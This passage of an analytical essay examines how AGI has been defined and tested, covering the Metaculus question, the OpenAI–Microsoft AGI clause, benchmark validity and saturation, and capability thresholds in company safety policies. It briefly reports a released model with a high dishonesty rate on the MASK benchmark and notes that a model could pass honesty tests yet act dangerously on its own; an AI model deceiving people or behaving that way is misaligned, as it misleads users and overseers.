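Combining several tests ought to make a definition harder to satisfy by a shortcut. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, tried this on the forecasting site Metaculus, where users predict dates and probabilities. The full wording appears in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). One system has to meet four criteria:

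- It reliably passes a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize".
- It scores at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as a collection called Winogrande.
- It does as well as the top quarter of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
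- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explores all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning in the exam or report its progress in the game. This requirement is meant to stop developers from simply joining four specialized systems. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

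Several of these components soon caused trouble. The Loebner Prize had already held its last contest when the question opened in January 2020, so Metaculus's administrators had to decide what a silver medal would have required. They settled on an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because old transcripts showed judges asking the programs Winograd questions. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), left no room for such an interpretation, and the site resolved it as "Ambiguous" in March 2025.

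The Winograd criterion was nearly obsolete from the beginning, since a model had passed 90 per cent on the standard set two months earlier. Winogrande has about 44,000 sentences, but paid online workers wrote them, and Kocijan and colleagues consider many of them flawed. The limit on SAT exams in the training data became almost impossible to check once companies trained models on much of the web and kept the details secret. Some copies of the question omit this limit.

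The Atari criterion has held up best. DQN struggled with this game even with roughly nine times as much practice.

*Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, February 2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, considered three of the four criteria met. He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the exam and GPT-4.5 with the conversation, leaving only the Atari game. But the question requires a single system, and these are three different models. Jones and Bergen's five-minute games with members of the public are also a much less demanding test than a Loebner final. The LessWrong post calls the conversation the hardest of the four criteria, because expert judges can look for a program's weak point and keep pressing on it.

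According to The Decoder, the Metaculus community's estimate was 2050 in early 2020. It later moved to October 2042, and about a year after that to January 2026. The question was still open in the second half of 2026, when the median estimate was 3 September 2027, with half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029.

A change in the estimate can reflect news about AI or a new reading of the criteria, and outsiders can't easily separate the two. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in October 2027, while the estimate for *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029. Different numbers of people answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that many forecasters expected a fairly lenient ruling on the Loebner criterion.

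Even an undisputed pass would be only modest evidence of breadth, because developers know all four tasks in advance and only the conversation could include something they hadn't prepared for. A developer could train one language model on pronouns, exam questions and a single Atari game. The model would count as unified, because the same network would do all three and could talk about them, yet it might be no better than before at anything else.

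### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had more at stake in the definition of AGI than a Metaculus forecaster, who loses points for misjudging one. Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology and received a share of its revenue, but important parts of the arrangement would change once OpenAI's board decided that the company had achieved AGI. The company's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

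Press reports in December 2024 said that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a more precise criterion, under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could earn about $100 billion in profit for its early investors. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a poor measure of generality. A narrow product with a huge market could earn that much, and a very general system might earn less if competitors sold something similar cheaply.

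The clause also gave OpenAI a stake in deciding whether it had reached AGI. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, which is the reverse of the usual incentive in a safety framework. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration (Willison 2026 quotes the successive terms). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The revenue share had no such end date and, according to OpenAI, would continue until the panel verified AGI.

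The same agreement covered the case in which Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself before any declaration. For this, the companies set thresholds of computing power well above what leading models then needed. Computing power may indicate ability less well than an expert's judgement, but both sides can measure it.

On 27 April 2026 the companies replaced the test of general AI with dates, so the panel never had to rule. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030. OpenAI (2026) cited "greater predictability" as a benefit of the new agreement. Dates could replace the test, even with large sums at stake, because the clause only divided up money. A safety framework can't rely on dates, since a model may become dangerous earlier or later than expected.

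### "The AGI era"

By September 2026, OpenAI could announce AGI without affecting its contract. At a briefing for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also said he thought "we're there" but would leave it to readers to decide.

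Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote a few days later that AGI had arrived. On a podcast shortly before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He also doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general". Looking for such tasks is close to ARC Prize's criterion, and has the advantage that critics can settle the question by producing an example.

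Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions. What counts as "economically valuable work" depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI's other definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", does not specify which humans, at which tasks or with what tools. She concluded that, on the public evidence, Astra had not achieved AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. That is a strong argument against Brockman's claim, but without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra falls short of AGI either.

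Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that independent researchers and benchmark creators attributed Astra's records to heavily optimised prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, since Astra also far outscored earlier models on ARC-AGI-3 with the minimal harness.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) more usefully compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed, and found that none was generally accepted. For Turing's test, it had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. It also pointed out that OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, was produced by an unreleased model stronger than Astra, and that Astra had formalised and checked it. Mollick counted other models' achievements towards the Metaculus criteria, but a claim about Astra should rest on Astra's own.

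One proposal in the AGI Society's comparison has an explicit pass mark. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to this list in his response to Huang. The test resembles the Metaculus definition but allows two failures, so it could still be decided if one component were lost.

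### Graded definitions

Astra's results are uneven. OpenAI reports that it solved 97.6 per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. A yes-or-no definition of general AI does not show differences like this, and two groups of researchers have proposed scales instead.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, from 2023, rates a system's performance separately from its breadth. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Levels of AGI* rates Deep Blue a virtuoso, but only as a narrow system. It places the ChatGPT of 2023 among general systems, at the lowest level, "emerging", meaning roughly as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better.

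In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed measuring progress towards general AI as a percentage instead. They divided human cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and speed, weighted them equally, and set 100 per cent at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

The DeepMind levels specify which people a system must match, but the team did not supply the tasks needed to assign a level. Hendrycks and colleagues did specify tests, so others can check their scores and see what is missing. But their total score, like an average over Atari games, can hide a serious gap. A system with full marks for everything else but no long-term memory would score 90 per cent, and so would one that was slightly below human level at everything. The first might be unable to hold down a job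 that the second could do.

With either scale, somebody still has to choose a cut-off. EU law, for example, has separate rules for models with "significant generality", which means deciding which models qualify. The ten separate scores are more useful for writing rules than their total, because a rule can refer to the one ability that matters for it, as most safety frameworks already do.

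## What passing a test shows, and when reinterpreting it is fair

People who believe that general AI has already arrived often accuse the doubters of moving the goalposts. Their complaint is an argument in three steps:

1. Researchers offered a test as a sign of general intelligence.
2. A system passed it.
3. Therefore, either the system is general or its critics have changed the standard.

Chess and Turing's test both seem to fit this pattern. But the argument depends on what the researchers promised, whose rules the system followed, and whether those two conclusions are the only ones possible.

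### What a pass was supposed to prove

Passing a test can be a sign of general intelligence in three senses. If passing is *necessary*, a system that fails can't be general, but one that passes might not be either. If passing is *sufficient*, every system that passes is general. If passing is only *evidence*, a system that passes is more likely to be general.

The complaint is strongest against people who said that passing a test would be enough to show general intelligence, as Hofstadter did when he predicted that only a general intelligence would beat everyone at chess. It does not apply to ARC Prize, which said in 2025 only that AGI has not arrived as long as people still beat machines at its games. By that standard, a general system must do well at the games but may need other abilities too.

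Scholars disagree about which sense Turing had in mind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he treated success in his game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might play badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* interprets him as treating success as evidence of thinking, which is stronger or weaker depending on how long the conversations last, how skilled the interrogators are and how many games are played. On this reading, GPT-4.5's success in five-minute chats with students should slightly raise our confidence that it thinks, and success in a Loebner final with expert judges would have raised it much more.

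The philosopher Ned Block published the standard objection to the stronger reading in 1981. He imagined a creature, now called Blockhead, that converses as well as a person by looking up stored replies to everything anyone could say to it. Block thought it had "all of the intelligence of a toaster". If he was right, passing can't be logically sufficient for intelligence. Nobody could build Blockhead, because by McDermott's calculation a table for 50 exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries, far too many to fit in the observable universe. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, ruling out a giant table doesn't rule out more practical shortcuts.

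Shieber (2008), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tried to reconcile this objection with a widespread feeling that, if a machine really passed a full Turing test, only "orneriness" would make us deny that it was intelligent. Treating the pass as evidence does this quite well, because evidence can be overwhelming without being proof. Its strength depends on how often systems that are not general would pass too:

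odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a general system passes ÷ chance that a non-general system passes)

Suppose you think a new system has a 10 per cent chance of being general, or odds of 1 to 9. If general systems pass the test 90 per cent of the time and other systems pass 10 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the probability to 50 per cent. If other systems actually pass 60 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability to about 14 per cent.

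This is a good defence of people who changed their minds about chess. They had assumed that a narrow program had almost no chance of beating the world champion, and then a plainly narrow program did. They could revise that estimate without changing their idea of intelligence. The complaint overlooks the possibility that the test's supporters were wrong about what it takes to pass.

### Whose rules

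Some systems passed only after someone changed the rules. The University of Reading treated Turing's forecast about the year 2000 as a pass mark. OpenAI's o3 exceeded 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 by spending far more than the contest allowed, and GPT-6 Astra matched human efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 only with a harness that ARC Prize adopted months after launch. Critics who say these systems did not meet the original standard are keeping to it.

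Critics can change the rules as well. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing excluded the trick questions that computer scientists use to expose chatbots, such as Levesque-style pronoun puzzles. The adversarial test in the Metaculus definition would allow such questions. But a critic who insists on an hour of questioning by experts isn't changing Turing's rules, because he mentioned five minutes of questioning only in his forecast and set no length for the game.

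The same encyclopedia entry, apparently written before Jones and Bergen's study, says that no reported test had followed Turing's specifications. It also says that in 1952 Turing expected it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed. Because he never set the number of games or a scoring rule, people can still disagree in good faith about whether GPT-4.5 passed his test.

### The AI effect

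In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described what is known as the *AI effect*, in which people stop counting a problem as evidence of intelligence once a machine has solved it. A popular version, which Hofstadter quoted in 1979 and credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) attributes a motive to Hofstadter's version, that people downgrade the skills machines master to keep humanity special. Hofstadter himself had downgraded chess in 1996.

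There is some experimental evidence for the motive. In a study described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Monin and Santoro had about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of 20 traits is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think machines lack, such as personality and morality. But the question was about being human, not being intelligent, so the study doesn't show that researchers judge tests this way.

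The complaint is more convincing when it doesn't depend on motives or on any one test. In a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They accept that no single test is definitive but say that "evidence accumulates", according to extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They also want critics to judge machines as they judge people, from conversation and problem-solving, without examining their internal workings.

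Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes researchers who sort the evidence for general AI into three tiers. The lowest includes adequate conversation, the next includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They judged that models had reached the second tier and that few people ever reach the third. No result could change the view of a critic who dismisses every test after a machine has passed it and never names one that would count.

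In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus replied that their opponents were the ones redefining AGI. They cited Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Researchers used benchmarks as proxies for that ability, and on this view a system that passes them without having the ability shows that the proxies are imperfect. For example, pigeons in a 1964 study learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even new ones, but this is no evidence that they can reason flexibly about other things.

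Some of the evidence about AI in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) has aged badly. The paper played down the mathematical results of the time as fast recombination of known techniques, sometimes on obscure problems, which is hard to say of OpenAI's later proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. The paper is still right that different processes can produce the same answer. But it goes too far in saying that benchmarks have "no value" for inferring general intelligence from correct answers, because a pass is worthless as evidence only if systems without general intelligence pass as often as systems with it.

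The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the Daily Nous post, defended judging machines differently from people. A quick glance is enough to recognise fruit in a shop, he argued, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations. That seems a good reason to test machines more thoroughly than people. But Maudlin added that no output, however good, would persuade him by itself. No test could settle a disagreement with someone who holds that view. A test can show critics to be wrong if they predict a particular failure, as McDermott invites them to do in his test for narrowness.

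Chen and his co-authors are right that weak evidence can add up. If passing each of ten independent tests multiplies the odds by 1.5, passing all ten multiplies them by about 58, which raises a probability of 10 per cent to about 86 per cent. But if one shortcut is enough to pass all ten, the later passes add almost nothing to the first. How much evidence the passes provide together therefore depends on why each test became easier to pass.

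### Why scores lose their meaning

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. When construct validity is weak, a system can do well on the test without having the ability. Deep Blue, for example, played chess well without the capacity for general thought that people had taken chess to test.

A valid test can also stop working when developers make a high score their goal, as described by *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people target it. Companies may train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble the test, and its score can then rise much faster than the ability the score used to indicate.

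A system can score high without the ability a test was meant to measure, either because the test was always weak or because developers aimed at it. The score alone doesn't show which happened. To separate the cases, imagine that the designers kept the test secret, then years later gave it to systems whose developers had never heard of it or anything similar. If systems without the ability would still score high, the test was weak from the beginning. If only systems with the ability would do well, but systems built after the test is published do equally well without the ability, then developers have spoiled a good test by aiming at it.

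The Winograd Schema Challenge would have failed even if kept secret, if its designers' explanation is right, because a model can learn which words go together from ordinary text. Secrecy would have made ARC-AGI-1 last longer, if ARC Prize is right that models practised on huge numbers of similar grids.

Scores can lose their value for other reasons too:

- **Leaked test items.** A model may have seen the questions in training and simply remember the answers. Fresh questions of the same kind expose this, since scores on one test usually predict scores on a similar one, and *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) treats a failure of that prediction as possible evidence of a leak. They don't expose a model that has practised the format, because it does well on the fresh questions too.
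- **Changed conditions.** Two scores can both be correct and still not be comparable, because one system had more time, better tools or a different harness. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings.
- **No headroom.** A saturated test no longer separates the leading systems, though their scores may still be accurate. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation of a valid benchmark is good news, because it means that models have mastered the task.
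- **No organiser.** Somebody has to run the test, recruit judges and enforce the rules. When the Loebner Prize ended, its silver medal became impossible to win, however good chatbots became.

Several of these can occur together, as in Akhtar and colleagues' example of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that scores increasingly depended on whether a model had seen the relevant software projects in training.

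### What researchers found when they examined benchmarks

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argued that no dataset can measure general ability. They took their title from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. He finds a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, then a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

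Raji and her co-authors used two main examples: ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. ImageNet had 20 times as many categories as the most popular earlier collections, and one of its creators described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Raji and her co-authors replied that size doesn't make a collection representative. They argued that designers of general benchmarks had mostly gathered whatever tasks were easily available, instead of choosing tasks based on a theory of the ability in question. They didn't object to benchmarks for specific practical tasks, such as transcribing speech. They argued from a few prominent cases, so their paper can't show how common the problem is.

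For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then selected and reviewed 445.

| What the papers reported | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
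| A comparison with people | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the papers that gave a definition, nearly half used one that other researchers would dispute. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Borrowed questions can also mislead, according to the review. Examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with for a mathematics exam that bans calculators, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how the model will handle larger numbers.

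These figures are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also records only the evidence of validity that teams reported, and a team can cite evidence for a bad benchmark or omit it for a good one.

In 2019 Chollet proposed a more direct check, measuring how well success on a benchmark predicts success on a range of real-world tasks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues compared benchmarks with one another, which is easier. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their designers said they measured. If the designers were right, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models similarly, and their rankings should agree less with those from a knowledge benchmark.

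The results often contradicted both expectations. Safety benchmarks with the same label frequently agreed only weakly, while benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same one. For example, the accuracy score on BBQ, a set of questions meant to reveal social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. Companies often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so a company could report progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning.

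Capability benchmarks agree closely with one another, and both sides of the goalpost dispute could cite this. The agreement may arise because models have one broad ability that helps with everything, which would support Chen's view, or because the benchmarks reward something less interesting, such as familiarity with exam questions. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept, so at least part of the agreement may come from the format. Whichever explanation is right, ten passes on such benchmarks are much weaker evidence than ten independent results.

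The saturation study by Akhtar and colleagues also looked for properties of benchmarks that go with saturation. About 43 per cent of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with about 55 per cent of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly because the same gap in scores gives a lower saturation index when there are more questions. Only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, which is too few to conclude that secrecy doesn't help prevent saturation.

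Forty of the benchmarks had documented flaws, such as leaked or mislabelled questions, and these were saturated more often than the rest. They were also older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9 for the others, so the flaws may not be the reason. The study suggested that benchmarks written by experts last longer and gave ARC-AGI as an example, but the first two versions of ARC-AGI are now saturated. Counts like these show how often benchmarks stop separating the leading models, but finding out why a particular score lost its meaning requires looking at that test's history.

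### When a new reading is fair

A reinterpretation that someone stated before the result can't be an excuse invented to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. Before any model did well at ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said that saturating it would not prove AGI. Hofstadter warned in 2011 that programs would beat the Winograd schemas by brute force, and they did eight years later.

When someone objects after a system passes a test that the result means less than it seems, what matters most is what that person and the test's designers said beforehand. Other commentators' earlier statements are weaker evidence, because with enough commentators, somebody will have said almost anything in advance. The same standard applies to supporters, who can't claim after a pass that the test proves general intelligence unless they said so beforehand.

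A new interpretation of a test result may be correct even if it is proposed only after a machine passes, but its supporters need evidence beyond the pass itself. The designers of the Winograd challenge could point to the sentences that simple word associations would solve, and they admitted that their own expectation had been wrong. A critic who accepted the test until a machine passed it, and who offers no such evidence, is unfairly changing the standard.

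| Test | Fate | Main cause | What people had said beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess against the world champion | Met, reinterpreted, abandoned | Weak construct validity | Hofstadter expected the winner to be a general intelligence |
| Stanford's general game playing contest | Abandoned, with no pass mark | No organiser | Nobody had defined a pass |
| General Video Game AI, planning track | Not met, with no pass mark | None: winners still lost about half their games | Nobody had defined a pass |
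| 57 Atari games | Met, reinterpreted, still in use | Weak construct validity, because the human baseline was low | Toromanoff and colleagues had published the comparison with world records a year earlier |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Mark exceeded outside the rules, then reinterpreted | Optimisation aimed at the test, then no headroom | Chollet's definition already discounted skill gained through practice |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Met in the 2026 contest | No headroom among commercial models | Chollet's definition applied here too |
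| ARC-AGI-3 | Mark reached only with the later harness | Changed conditions | ARC Prize said that saturation would not prove AGI |
| Turing's test, in five-minute games | Met, reinterpreted | Weak construct validity | Turing's own claim is in dispute, and Block objected in 1981 |
| Loebner silver medal | Abandoned, never met | No organiser | The rules defined a pass, but no program achieved one |
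| Winograd schemas | Designers conceded defeat, then reinterpreted it | Weak construct validity | The designers expected a pass to require common sense, and Hofstadter did not |
| Metaculus definition | Still open | No organiser for the conversation test, and possible leaks in the exam | The question defines a pass as "weakly general" AI |
| AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft | Abandoned before any ruling | None: the companies chose dates instead | The contract stated what a declaration would change |

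## Kinds of capability threshold in company policies and laws

Whether a reinterpretation is fair depends largely on what people said before the result. A developer or legislature writes a safety threshold down in advance, so its exact wording matters. Most thresholds depend on one of five things: what a model can do, how much it adds to what people could do without it, the estimated risk, the pace of AI progress, or the computing power used in training. At least one company has also used a benchmark score.

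### What a model can do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

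An evaluator can test for such abilities fairly directly, by giving the model a system to break into. The evaluator doesn't have to estimate who would misuse the model or how much damage they would do. Some of the wording is still open to interpretation, such as how many systems count as "many". An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the framework gives no details of the tests.

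A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards. OpenAI first applied the Critical level in September 2026, to GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, according to its *Path to Astra*. By then it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

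OpenAI sets levels only for dangers that meet five conditions, including that tests can closely track the potential for harm. Dangers that don't meet all five, such as help with nuclear weapons, go into a research category.

### Uplift over a baseline

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the September 2025 wording with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber level if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The biological level uses the same phrase and concerns people with low to medium resources. To apply either level, evaluators must judge how much more harm would occur with the model than in a world without generative AI.

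In April 2026 Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels, which a model reaches before the critical ones. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model at a tracked level gets an assessment and proportionate safeguards. This is much like the buffer Karnofsky proposed.

One company can use several kinds of threshold. OpenAI uses an uplift threshold for its High level in biology, but not for its cyber levels. A model reaches the High biology level if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

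The baseline year can decide the result. Suppose that 10 per cent of novices succeed at a harmless practice task with the tools of 2021, 15 per cent with last year's AI models and 18 per cent with a new model. The new model raises the success rate by 80 per cent compared with 2021, but by only 20 per cent compared with last year's models. If every developer used the most recent models as the baseline, models could go from harmless to dangerous in small steps without any of them crossing a threshold. OpenAI's fixed year prevents this, although its framework separately lets the company consider what other developers have released when it judges the risk.

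Anthropic's biological thresholds have no number or baseline year. In version 3.2 of its policy, from April 2026, the higher one covers models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams build weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's comment that, if the threshold is taken at face value, "many models already" give such teams significant help. Anthropic called that reading too literal and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right about what it meant, but a word as vague as "significantly" lets a developer choose the meaning after seeing what its model can do.

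### Risk, pace and computing power

An estimated-risk threshold combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Aircraft regulators have long used such thresholds. They require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean fewer than one per billion flight hours. AI companies mostly estimate risk without a number. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company models the severity and likelihood of particular scenarios to guide its tests. Anthropic's policy calls for a compelling argument that a model does not significantly raise the chance that an individual or small team causes a catastrophe.

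Pace thresholds concern the speed of AI progress rather than any one model's abilities. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement covers a model that lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, because the acceleration must happen before anyone can measure it. The same level has a leading indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which is an ordinary capability threshold. Anthropic's pace threshold is met if the rate of progress doubles and automated research could plausibly be the cause. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

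Lawmakers prefer to base thresholds on computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Extra duties begin above 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California. OpenAI does not use this kind of threshold in its main policy, but follows the legal figures in a separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

### A benchmark score as a safety limit

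In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework with a pass mark that anyone could check. The company would release a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. This is a reasonable complaint about construct validity, since a model could answer MASK's questions honestly and still behave dangerously when acting on its own.

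About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. The company argued that this was no serious concern because people would use the model for programming rather than as a general assistant. Its framework had made no such exception, so judged by what the company had said beforehand, this was an unfair reinterpretation. But outsiders could see at once that the model had not met the threshold, which they usually can't do when a threshold depends on a word like "significantly". xAI issued a new framework in December to comply with California's law (xAI, 2025), and a further version took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026).

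### One model under several rules

A hypothetical model automatically finds and exploits flaws in the booking software used by small hotels. Its developer trained it with 8 × 10²⁴ operations. Analysts expect it to add $40 million a year to the damage from cybercrime, and it is dishonest in 55 per cent of MASK's tests. AI progress has not sped up.

| Rule | Kind | Does the model cross it? |
|---|---|---|
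| OpenAI, High level for cybersecurity | Capability | Yes, on a literal reading: it automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| Google DeepMind, cyber level | Uplift | Probably not: $40 million is hardly "severe scale" |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | None since February 2026 | It can't, because there is no threshold |
| OpenAI, Critical pace of self-improvement | Pace | No |
| EU, presumption of systemic risk | Computing power | No, by a small margin |
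| xAI's 2025 honesty limit | Benchmark score | Yes |

If both companies applied their policies correctly, OpenAI would have to add safeguards before releasing this model, while Google DeepMind could release it without reaching its critical level. A second model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations but useless at hacking, would exceed the legal thresholds for computing power but fall below both companies' cyber thresholds.

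Anthropic had earlier described a possible cyber threshold but said it was unclear where to draw the line. It dropped the category in version 3.0 of its policy without settling the question, though it continued to test its models' hacking ability.

### Expected harm

Anterola and colleagues want a common unit so that outsiders can compare thresholds like these. For misuse, they propose expected harm, which they calculate for each type of attack:

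expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

One of their examples is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. They assume that large companies face 50,000 attempts a year without AI, that half succeed and that each success costs $4 million:

50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million = $100 billion

They then suppose that the public can use a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Attackers make 10 per cent more attempts, and 60 per cent of the extra ones succeed:

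5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The 60 per cent comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six out of ten trials. With nine other types of attack, the total added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the harm from each type by a factor for how the developer releases the model:

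| Form of release | Factor for ransomware | Added harm from ransomware | Total added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | $24 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public online access | 1 | $12 billion | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.009 | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |

The paper compares these totals with $1 billion, a figure taken from California's law. To get below that figure, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows. This gives auditors something definite to check, namely how often vetting, monitoring and other protections fail to stop the wrong people.

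The researchers make clear that the inputs are mostly their own guesses, and the result is very sensitive to some of them. They also estimated an attacker's chance of success by multiplying the chances for each step of an attack, and got 8.4 per cent instead of 60. That would reduce the cost of the extra ransomware attacks from $12 billion to $1.7 billion. The estimate could also be too low, because it covers only the additional attempts, and existing criminals could use the model too. If their success rate rose from 50 to 60 per cent, this would add another $20 billion.

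A more serious problem with using the total as a threshold is that it barely depends on the model's skill at difficult attacks. By the same method, a model that never completes the simulated attack is still estimated to add $49.9 billion a year, almost all of it from phishing and other common crimes. Defenders also benefit most from AI against these crimes, but the calculation leaves defence out. The comparison with $1 billion is also inexact, because California's figure applies to a single incident and the totals cover a whole year.

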